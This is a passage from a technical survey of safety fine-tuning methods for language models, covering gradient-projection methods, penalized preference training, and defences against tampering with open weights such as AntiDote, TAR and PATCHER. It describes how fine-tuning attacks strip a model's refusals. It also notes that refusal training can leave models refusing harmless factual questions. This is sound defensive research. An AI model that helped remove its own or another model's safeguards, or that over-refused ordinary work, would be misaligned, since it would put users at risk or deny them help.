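The safety data consisted of 10,000 prompts with refusals written by GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the results of supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), the method NPO derives from, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. StrongReject scores a model's resistance to two attacks that disguise harmful requests, and WildChat gives the percentage of toxic user prompts that the model refused. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and IFEval tests whether the model follows exact instructions. Higher numbers are better throughout.

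| Model | Training | StrongReject | WildChat | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 44.8 | 16.0 | 3.3 | 73.5 | 64.3 |
| | Refusals only | 95.5 | 65.8 | 0.5 | 72.1 | 51.9 |
| | With 10,000 general examples | 73.2 | 35.2 | 3.5 | 70.9 | 56.9 |
| | With OGPSA | 97.1 | 63.6 | 3.0 | 70.6 | 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 56.6 | 15.8 | 1.9 | 71.1 | 67.3 |
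| | Refusals only | 99.9 | 59.4 | 0.3 | 69.0 | 43.3 |
| | With 10,000 general examples | 75.7 | 17.6 | 4.1 | 66.7 | 59.2 |
| | With OGPSA | 94.5 | 45.8 | 3.3 | 70.0 | 57.7 |

On Qwen, OGPSA restored nearly all of the instruction-following ability lost in refusal training, with almost no loss of safety. On Llama, it restored about 60 per cent of that ability and lost 14 points on WildChat. Mixing in general examples also protected capabilities but reduced safety much more.

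Sun and colleagues summarize ten tests by an average gain, which OGPSA raised from 34.0 to 42.7 per cent on Qwen. The individual scores are a better guide, because this average is the mean of the relative changes from the original model and a test with a tiny starting score can dominate it. SimpleQA, where the score rose from 0.5 to 3.0 per cent, accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement.

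Some of the lost capability may be over-refusal. All the fine-tuning answers were refusals, so the model may have learned to refuse factual questions too, which would lower its scores. One baseline, Llama trained on refusals with low-rank adapters, refused 81 per cent of the toxic prompts but scored only 10 per cent on GPQA. Guessing would give 25 per cent, since each question has four options, so the model must often have failed to choose any.

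Protecting mathematics protected factual recall. When Sun and colleagues replaced both reference sets with 200 GSM8K problems, Qwen scored 3.4 per cent on SimpleQA after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 0.8 per cent without projection. A direction that preserves the habit of answering also helps to explain this result, because it would have the same effect whatever the subject. But the explanation is incomplete, because 200 helpfulness examples alone raised the score only to 1.2 per cent.

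### A safe direction that curves into damage

A first-order guarantee can fail badly over a long step. Suppose a capability depends on the prediction θ₂ − θ₁², whose target is 0. At the origin, the prediction is correct and its gradient is (0, 1). A step along θ₁ is orthogonal to that gradient, so projecting out the gradient doesn't change the step. After a step of length t, the prediction is −t² and the squared loss is t⁴.

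| Step t | Prediction | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |

A step ten times as long does ten thousand times as much damage, so a developer who checks the capability after a short trial run could easily conclude that the direction is harmless.

Recomputing the gradient during training reduces the error. At a point with θ₁ = 0.5, the gradient is (−1, 1), so the permitted direction is (1, 1) and θ₂ rises together with θ₁. If the developer updates the direction each time θ₁ grows by 0.1, the loss at θ₁ = 1 is 0.01 instead of 1. Updating every 0.01 lowers it to 0.0001. The remaining error never disappears, because projection prevents new damage to first order but doesn't repair old damage. Ordinary training on the reference examples would repair it.

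The results of Sun and colleagues are consistent with this on one test, SimpleQA. When they trained Qwen with DPO, it scored 3.35 per cent with the protected directions recomputed every five steps and 2.91 per cent with them recomputed every ten. With directions fixed from the start, it scored 1.50 per cent, no better than the 1.57 per cent without any projection. The evidence is thin, though, because MMLU was highest with fixed directions.

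*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) derives the same fourth power for the reverse situation, in which fine-tuning on another task erodes a model's safety. Under its assumptions, the loss of a protected skill early in training grows at least in proportion to t⁴, where t measures training progress. Curvature is again the cause, and it makes smoothly growing damage look sudden.

The recorded examples in NSPO don't have this problem, since each layer is linear in its own weights and its inputs don't change. The drawback is that NSPO forbids many more directions.

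### How much room is left for safety

Refusal training can't use protected directions. OGPSA protects at most two directions out of about seven billion, so running out is rarely a concern. In NSPO, however, each independent input vector removes a direction from every row of a weight matrix, so enough varied examples would leave none for refusal training.

In four models, *Safety at One Shot* split each layer's gradient for a single refusal into independent directions and found that the 20 strongest account for 86 to 95 per cent of the gradient's squared length. Safety training may therefore need only a few directions, but they have to lie outside the protected subspace. If one direction holds 90 per cent of the squared length and is protected, the projected gradient is only about a third as long as the original, even if every other direction is free.

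Niu and colleagues report that increasing the number of general examples preserves capabilities better but makes the model less safe, because the null space shrinks. Their detailed scores show a weaker pattern. Across six safety tests, Qwen complied with an average of 4.1 per cent of harmful prompts when 512 examples defined the null space, 4.9 per cent with 1,024 and 4.5 per cent with 2,048. Raising the eigenvalue threshold a hundredfold, from 0.0005 to 0.05, lowered the average only from 4.7 to 4.2 per cent. In these experiments, then, the null space still left plenty of room for safety training.

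The problem is harder when harmless prompts, such as a crime writer's, produce nearly the same vectors inside a model as harmful ones. Preserving the model's responses to the harmless prompts then also preserves its tendency to answer the harmful ones. A larger null space elsewhere doesn't help, so the developer has to accept some damage to capabilities or find features that distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

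### Protecting safety from the user's data

When a customer fine-tunes a model that is already safe, the goal is to preserve safety while the model learns the customer's task. SEAL drops some of the training examples. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps all of them and changes the gradients. For this, the company that runs the fine-tuning needs a small trusted set of harmful prompts, 100 by default.

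At each step, SafeGrad computes the gradient of the user's loss, F, and the gradient of an alignment loss, G. The alignment loss measures how far the model's predictions on the trusted prompts have moved from the original model's. If the gradients conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, SafeGrad removes the component of ∇F along ∇G. It then adds ρ∇G and takes a step against the sum. The resulting direction is

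$$d=\nabla F+\lambda\nabla G,\qquad \lambda=\rho+\max\left\{0,\;-\frac{\nabla F^{\top}\nabla G}{\|\nabla G\|^2}\right\}.$$

When the gradients conflict, this is the dynamic barrier direction that Cao and colleagues analysed, with β = ρ. Yi and colleagues describe their task as balancing two objectives, but their algorithm gives safety priority because, to first order, every step lowers the alignment loss by at least ηρ‖∇G‖², where η is the step size. SafeGrad is therefore a local method for the simple bilevel problem of fitting the user's data as well as possible among the models that respond to the trusted prompts as the original model does.

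An example with a single weight θ shows how SafeGrad differs from minimizing a weighted sum. Let G = θ²/2 and F = −0.5θ, so training on the user's data always increases θ. The sum F + G is lowest at θ = 0.5. Starting from θ = 0 with a step size of 0.1, SafeGrad first moves to 0.05. The two gradients now conflict, so the projection removes the user's gradient entirely, and θ falls back towards 0, the only minimizer of G.

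The alignment loss also suits the lower level. It is zero for the original model, so its minimum is attained. With only 100 prompts, a large network probably has many other minimizers, and the user's loss can be used to select among them.

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned models on sets of 1,000 examples. Between 5 and 25 per cent of each set was harmful, and the rest came from the ordinary task of deciding whether film reviews are positive. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that Gemma-3-4B answered unsafely after fine-tuning, and its accuracy on the film review task averaged over five proportions of harmful data. SafeInstr was also a baseline for SEAL. Lisa alternates between training on the user's data and on the trusted examples.

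| Method | Unsafe answers, 5% harmful data | Unsafe answers, 25% harmful data | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.9 | 53.8 | 94.3 |
| SafeInstr | 3.1 | 37.5 | 94.2 |
| Lisa | 13.1 | 44.5 | 94.1 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 4.2 | 93.7 |

SafeGrad did about as well on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, where an average of 2.9 and 5.8 per cent of answers were unsafe, respectively. It needed nearly four times as much compute as plain fine-tuning, mainly because it runs the original model alongside the new one.

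The projection's contribution is less clear. The cosine between the two gradients was only −0.05 when a quarter of the data were harmful, so the projection shortens the user's gradient by about 0.1 per cent. Such small corrections can add up over a thousand steps, but the alignment loss probably matters more. With only ten trusted prompts, SafeGrad produced 4.6 per cent unsafe answers with this loss and 31.5 per cent with the standard loss on written refusals. The ablations vary the loss, the number of prompts and ρ, but none uses the same alignment loss in a plain weighted sum, which would isolate the projection's effect.

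### Constraints and penalties on answers

A developer can also include both goals in the training objective instead of modifying the gradients. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the standard example. It trains one model to predict how helpful an answer is and another to predict how harmful it is, which is called its cost. Reinforcement learning then maximizes helpfulness subject to a limit on cost, using a multiplier on the cost that rises while the model exceeds the limit. Entesari and colleagues' unlearning method solves a similar constrained problem. In Niu and colleagues' formulation of Safe RLHF, the limit applies to the average cost, so nine answers with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of 5.

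The pipeline is also hard to run well, and including a constraint in the formula does not guarantee that the trained model satisfies it. When Niu and colleagues applied the pipeline to Qwen, compliance on HarmBench rose from 13.8 to 32.3 per cent, and the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 94.4 to 57.0 per cent.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, replace the constraint by a fixed penalty. Let r be an answer's helpfulness, and let s be 1 if the answer is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The model π should maximize

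$$\mathbb{E}\big[r-C\,s\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where KL measures the distance from a reference model π_ref, and C and β are positive constants. If any probabilities are possible, the best model has a simple formula. It gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\;e^{(r-Cs)/\beta}.$$

Take a harmful prompt with three possible answers, and let β be 1.

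| Answer | Reference probability | r | s | C = 0 | C = 5 | C → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 83% | 3% | 0% |
| Safe alternative | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 15% | 86% | 89% |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 2% | 11% | 11% |

As C grows, the probability of the unsafe answer goes to zero. The limit solves a simple bilevel problem. The lower level minimizes the probability of unsafe answers, and the upper level then maximizes helpfulness minus the distance penalty among the solutions. The distance penalty breaks the tie among safe answers by making the best probabilities unique. No finite C reaches this limit exactly, but the error shrinks exponentially in C, much faster than the 1/λ error in the one-weight example with squared distance.

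The formula also produces no over-refusal, because s is always 0 on a prompt without unsafe answers, so C drops out. In a real model, a larger penalty for unsafe answers can affect harmless prompts only because the model uses the same weights for all prompts.

Nguyen and colleagues train a model on pairs of answers, with labels for which answer is more helpful and whether each is safe. The formula fixes the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers, so they don't need separate models of helpfulness and cost. In the example, the safe alternative should be 3e, or about 8.2, times as likely as the refusal. BSO is a family of losses that push the model's ratios towards these values, and it includes an earlier method called SafeDPO. If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, BSO swaps their helpfulness labels. It discards pairs in which both answers are unsafe.

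BSO had the best combination of helpfulness and safety in tests on Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, ahead of Safe RLHF and SafeDPO. The size of the penalty C mattered more than one would expect from the formula. On the Qwen model the best value was 30, and larger penalties reduced helpfulness without making the answers safer. The loss contains the factor e^C for pairs with a safe winner and an unsafe loser. At C = 30 this factor is about ten trillion, so these pairs can overwhelm the rest of the data. The bilevel problem is well-posed in the limit of large C, but training gets harder as C grows.

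### Which problem each method solves

The written formula is a poor guide to what these algorithms do.

| Method | Problem as written | What the algorithm does | What separates models that refuse equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPO | Safety loss with a limit on lost performance | Approximates a bilevel problem, capabilities first | Recorded general examples, then the starting weights |
| OGPSA | Safety loss with first-order limits at each step | Restricts the direction of each step | Two average losses, then the path of training |
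| SafeGrad | Two objectives in balance | Approximates a bilevel problem, safety first | The user's data, then the starting weights |
| Safe RLHF | Helpfulness with a limit on cost | Adjusts a multiplier to solve the constrained problem | Predicted helpfulness and distance from the reference model |
| BSO | Helpfulness with a fixed penalty | Solves the penalized problem, which is bilevel only as C → ∞ | Preference labels and distance from the reference model |

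Of the five methods, only OGPSA doesn't state an optimization problem that its final model is meant to solve. Its protected directions change during training, so two runs that refresh them at different intervals have different restrictions and can produce different models, even if both reach the lowest safety loss.

The experiments with NSPO, OGPSA, SafeGrad and BSO do not measure over-refusal. Their safety tests consist of harmful prompts, so a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Their capability tests consist mainly of clearly harmless mathematics, code, facts and instructions. Sun and colleagues used XSTest, which pairs unsafe prompts with safe ones that sound similar, but they ran only the unsafe prompts. Running the safe ones would show directly whether a projection that preserves a model's mathematical ability also preserves its answer to the question about the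 Python process.

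## When the lower level is an adversary, in AntiDote

SafeGrad protects a model only while its developer also runs the fine-tuning. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can train the model on other data, and the developer can no longer screen examples or correct gradients. Researchers call harmful changes to published weights tampering. The defender, here the developer, has to release a model that still refuses harmful requests after a stranger has trained it.

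### The attacker chooses among the ties

Write θ′ for the weights after an attack, F(θ′) for the harm the attacked model would do, and G(θ′) for the attacker's training loss. Let R(θ) be the set of weights that the attacker can reach from the released weights θ within some budget, and G*(θ) the lowest training loss in that set. The defender's problem is

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{\theta'}\big\{F(\theta'):\ \theta'\in R(\theta),\ G(\theta')\le G^*(\theta)+\delta\big\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_c(\theta)\le\varepsilon.$$

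The supremum expresses the pessimistic reading, and the tolerance δ is included because no attacker trains to the exact minimum. The constraint limits the released model's capability loss.

When the lower level is an adversary, a large solution set is a weakness. Two attacked models may fit the attacker's data equally well, but only one may answer harmful requests outside that data, and the attacker can keep that one. In unlearning, a large solution set is an advantage because the developer controls both levels and can pick the most useful minimizer.

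*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) treats accidental damage to a model's safeguards as an average-case safety problem and deliberate misuse as a worst-case security problem. Stein and Zemkoho mention models for followers who cooperate only partly, which minimize a weighted average of the optimistic and pessimistic values. Such an average may suit accidental damage, but a defender worried about misuse needs the pessimistic value.

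Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, in *AntiDote*, which appeared at AAAI in 2026, state the problem as

$$\min_\theta\;\max_A\;F(A(\theta))\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_c(\theta)\le\varepsilon,$$

where A is an attack that turns θ into other weights. Their measure of harm compares a safe answer y_s with a harmful answer y_h to the same prompt:

$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\frac{\pi_\theta(y_h\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

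This attacker maximizes exactly what the defender minimizes, so all its best attacks are equally harmful, and it doesn't matter which one it uses. Real attackers fit a dataset of their own, and attacks that fit it equally well can differ in how harmful they are, so the choice between them does matter.

Sanyal and colleagues deliberately set no limit on the attacker's method or budget. Taken literally, this lets an attacker with full access overwrite θ with any other weights, so the maximum is the same for every θ, and every model that meets the capability requirement is a solution. The problem therefore needs a limit on the attacker's budget. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) provides a natural upper limit. It excludes attackers willing to spend a large share of the original training cost, since they could train their own model without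 safeguards.

Suppose a single weight θ sets how firmly a model refuses. The safeguard fails when θ falls below 0, and the capability requirement limits the defender to θ ≤ 3. If each attack step lowers θ by 0.01, the best defence is to start at θ = 3, which withstands 300 steps, but no permitted starting value withstands a longer attack.

### A network that generates attacks

Solving the inner problem would take a full fine-tuning run for every step of the defender's training. AntiDote replaces that run with a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs weights for another network. The defender trains low-rank adapters on top of the original model, and its updates alternate with the hypernetwork's.

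1. The defended model processes a harmful prompt, and the hypernetwork receives the resulting activations. It returns a low-rank patch, a small change to the weights of the layers under attack.
2. In the adversary's turn, the defender's adapters stay fixed, and the hypernetwork learns to produce patches that raise F.
3. In the defender's turn, the hypernetwork stays fixed, and the adapters learn to keep F low with the patch in place.
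4. During the same turn, the defender removes the patch and trains the clean model on general instructions and mathematics.

The defender's total loss is

$$F(\theta+\text{patch})+0.8\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}(\theta)+0.3\,\mathrm{KL},$$

where L_CE is the standard loss on the general data and KL is the clean model's distance from the original model. Computing both capability terms without the patch makes sense, because the capability requirement applies to the released model. But the tolerance ε has disappeared. Sanyal and colleagues chose the weights 0.8 and 0.3 by experiment, and the algorithm doesn't raise them if capabilities start to suffer, as the multiplier in PDU would.

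### Reported resistance and capability

Sanyal and colleagues applied AntiDote and six other methods to ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each model on data that was one-fifth harmful. The table shows some of their results, averaged over the ten models. Vaccine trains a model to keep refusing when its activations are perturbed, and Booster penalizes the progress that one simulated harmful step would make. TAR, by Tamirisa and colleagues, simulates longer attacks.

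| Method | Unsafe answers after fine-tuning (%) | Task accuracy after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 38.6 | 91.6 |
| RMU | 33.8 | 89.1 |
| Vaccine | 32.2 | 92.2 |
| TAR | 29.0 | 91.6 |
| Booster | 9.6 | 92.3 |
| AntiDote | 7.4 | 92.7 |

AntiDote had the fewest unsafe answers on nine of the ten models and the highest accuracy on eight. Its advantage over Booster was only 2.2 points, so Booster achieved most of the improvement with a single simulated step and no learned adversary. When the fine-tuning task was GSM8K, 8.8 per cent of AntiDote's answers were unsafe, compared with 6.5 per cent for Booster and 7.9 per cent for Vaccine.

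The accuracy column gives results for models after fine-tuning. It shows that honest customers can still adapt a defended model, which is valuable, but the constraint in the formula applies to the model at release.

The models also faced 52 attacks through prompts, internal activations and weights. AntiDote kept the rate of harmful answers low under most of them. Booster and TAR did slightly better on a few prompts that surround a harmful request with harmless material, perhaps because that material makes the activations look normal.

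### What later tests found

TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues first released in 2024, trains a model against randomly sampled fine-tuning runs of 64 steps. After 26 test attacks, a defended Llama-3-8B averaged 35.2 per cent on hazardous biology questions, compared with 70.5 per cent without a defence. TAR also lowered general accuracy by an average of 10.6 points across three hazardous subjects.

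Qi and colleagues repeated three of these attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the three failed completely, but the best run of each attack now exceeded 60 per cent. The original results fell within the range of the repeated runs, so they were accurate but incomplete. RepNoise, a defence that pushes the activations for harmful text towards noise, failed in the same way.

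Even before any attack, an early TAR model retained some of the knowledge that TAR was supposed to remove. Its score rose from about 25 per cent to above 45 with a different prompt format and graders who read the full answers. A later version no longer had this weakness but had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested Booster and TAR against attackers who retrain all the weights instead of small adapters. It also introduced PATCHER, which simulates an attack of several hundred steps and records the total change in the weights. PATCHER then trains the model to refuse both with and without that change, and reuses the same change for up to 1,000 steps to save computation. The next table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered after fine-tuning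 on three sources of harmful data.

| Method | Source used in PATCHER's training | Second source | Third source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 68.2 | 77.7 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 92.1 | 97.0 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 37.1 | 71.4 |

Booster did about as well as ordinary safety training here, although it was the strongest baseline in AntiDote's tests. The two papers use different models, attacks and graders, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the ranking depends on the attacker. PATCHER's own protection largely disappeared with the third source of data.

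### Why a simulated adversary proves little

AntiDote's adversary can produce only the low-rank patches that one hypernetwork has learned to generate. But it is stronger than a real attacker in one respect, because it can tailor a new patch to each prompt, while a fine-tuned model has to use the same weights for all prompts. The value of F during training is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true worst case. The paper has no theorem linking this value to the problem it states.

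Training against a narrow family of attacks can even make a model weaker against other attacks. Suppose a model has two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and its safeguard fails when either falls below 0. The capability requirement is θ₁ + θ₂ ≤ 4, and each attack step again lowers one weight by 0.01. If the simulated attacks change only θ₁, the best defence seems to be (4, 0), which withstands 400 steps on θ₁ but fails after one step on θ₂. The best defence against both kinds of attack is (2, 2), which withstands only 200 steps and would look worse in the simulation.

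AntiDote retrains its adversary regularly, so the adversary could learn to attack θ₂ if its patches can reach that weight. The defender might then strengthen θ₂ while weakening θ₁, until the adversary switches back to attacking θ₁. Without a convergence guarantee, the released model may depend on which of the two was updated last.

The theory behind PATCHER shows how the length of the simulation matters. Suppose a real attack takes T steps of size η, and the simulated attack takes T_sim steps, no more than T. The defender wants the gradient of the safety loss after the real attack but uses an estimate from the simulated one. Under smoothness assumptions and for small η, the error relative to the true gradient is at most about

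$$\eta\big[K_a T+c\,K_s\,(T-T_{\text{sim}})\big].$$

K_a and K_s are the largest rates at which the gradients of the attacker's loss and the safety loss change, and c bounds the ratio of the two gradients' lengths. An error below 1 guarantees that a small enough defensive step helps. If K_a, K_s and c are all 1 and η is 0.0001, simulating 300 steps of a 2,000-step attack bounds the error at 0.37. Simulating 300 steps of a 10,000-step attack bounds it at 1.97, which is too high for the guarantee. Simulating all 10,000 steps still leaves a bound of 1, because the estimate leaves out how a change in the released weights alters the course of the attack.

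The result also assumes that the attacker uses the defender's simulated data and step size. In the experiments, protection improved quickly as the simulation grew from 50 to 300 steps and then levelled off. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* suggests that differences between the training and test data eventually make the simulated attack diverge from the real one.

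### What a claim of robustness can mean

The pessimistic problem covers every near-optimal response, which no finite set of tests can do. Failed attacks therefore can't prove a general claim of robustness, though a single successful attack disproves it. Qi and colleagues recommend limited claims like those for burglary-resistant safes, where one rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. An equivalent claim for a language model would specify the permitted kinds of attack, the attacker's budget, the highest acceptable level of harm, and the capability that an attacked model must keep to be useful.

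A paper making such a claim should report the attacker's best run, because an attacker can repeat a failed attack, just as a user can sample many answers from an unlearned model. An average over different attacks can hide the most successful one. The strongest of the 26 attacks on TAR restored accuracy to 68 per cent, almost the undefended level, although the average was 35.2 per cent.

The budget matters just as much because the attacker chooses it after the release. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) classify fifteen defences, including AntiDote, and argue that each relies on a finite model of the attacker. They tested six of these defences, including Vaccine and Booster but not AntiDote, by continuing one fixed attack for three passes over its data. All 72 defended runs, across four models and three learning rates, left the model more harmful than it was at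 release. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A rise in harmfulness alone doesn't show that a defence is useless, since the defence may still have slowed the attacker down, so a comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, against 0.528 without a defence. On Zephyr-7B, however, a defence called VAA kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, though the defended model was less capable from the start, with an accuracy of 0.43 compared with 0.66 for the undefended model. Each run used a single seed, and a longer attack might still have succeeded.

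Fine-tuning is also only one way to misuse published weights. *TamperBench*, by Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), provides a common benchmark for fine-tuning and other tampering. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, because manipulating prompts or internal activations can take far fewer resources.

AntiDote's published results cover only the attacks that Sanyal and colleagues ran, at the budgets they used. To support a broader claim, independent testers would have to design attacks specifically against AntiDote, including ones that change all the weights and use unfamiliar data. They would repeat each attack with several seeds and continue until it succeeded or took about as many resources as training a comparable model from scratch. Plotting harm and capability against the resources used, for both the defended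 model and an undefended one, would show how much extra work the defence creates for an attacker.
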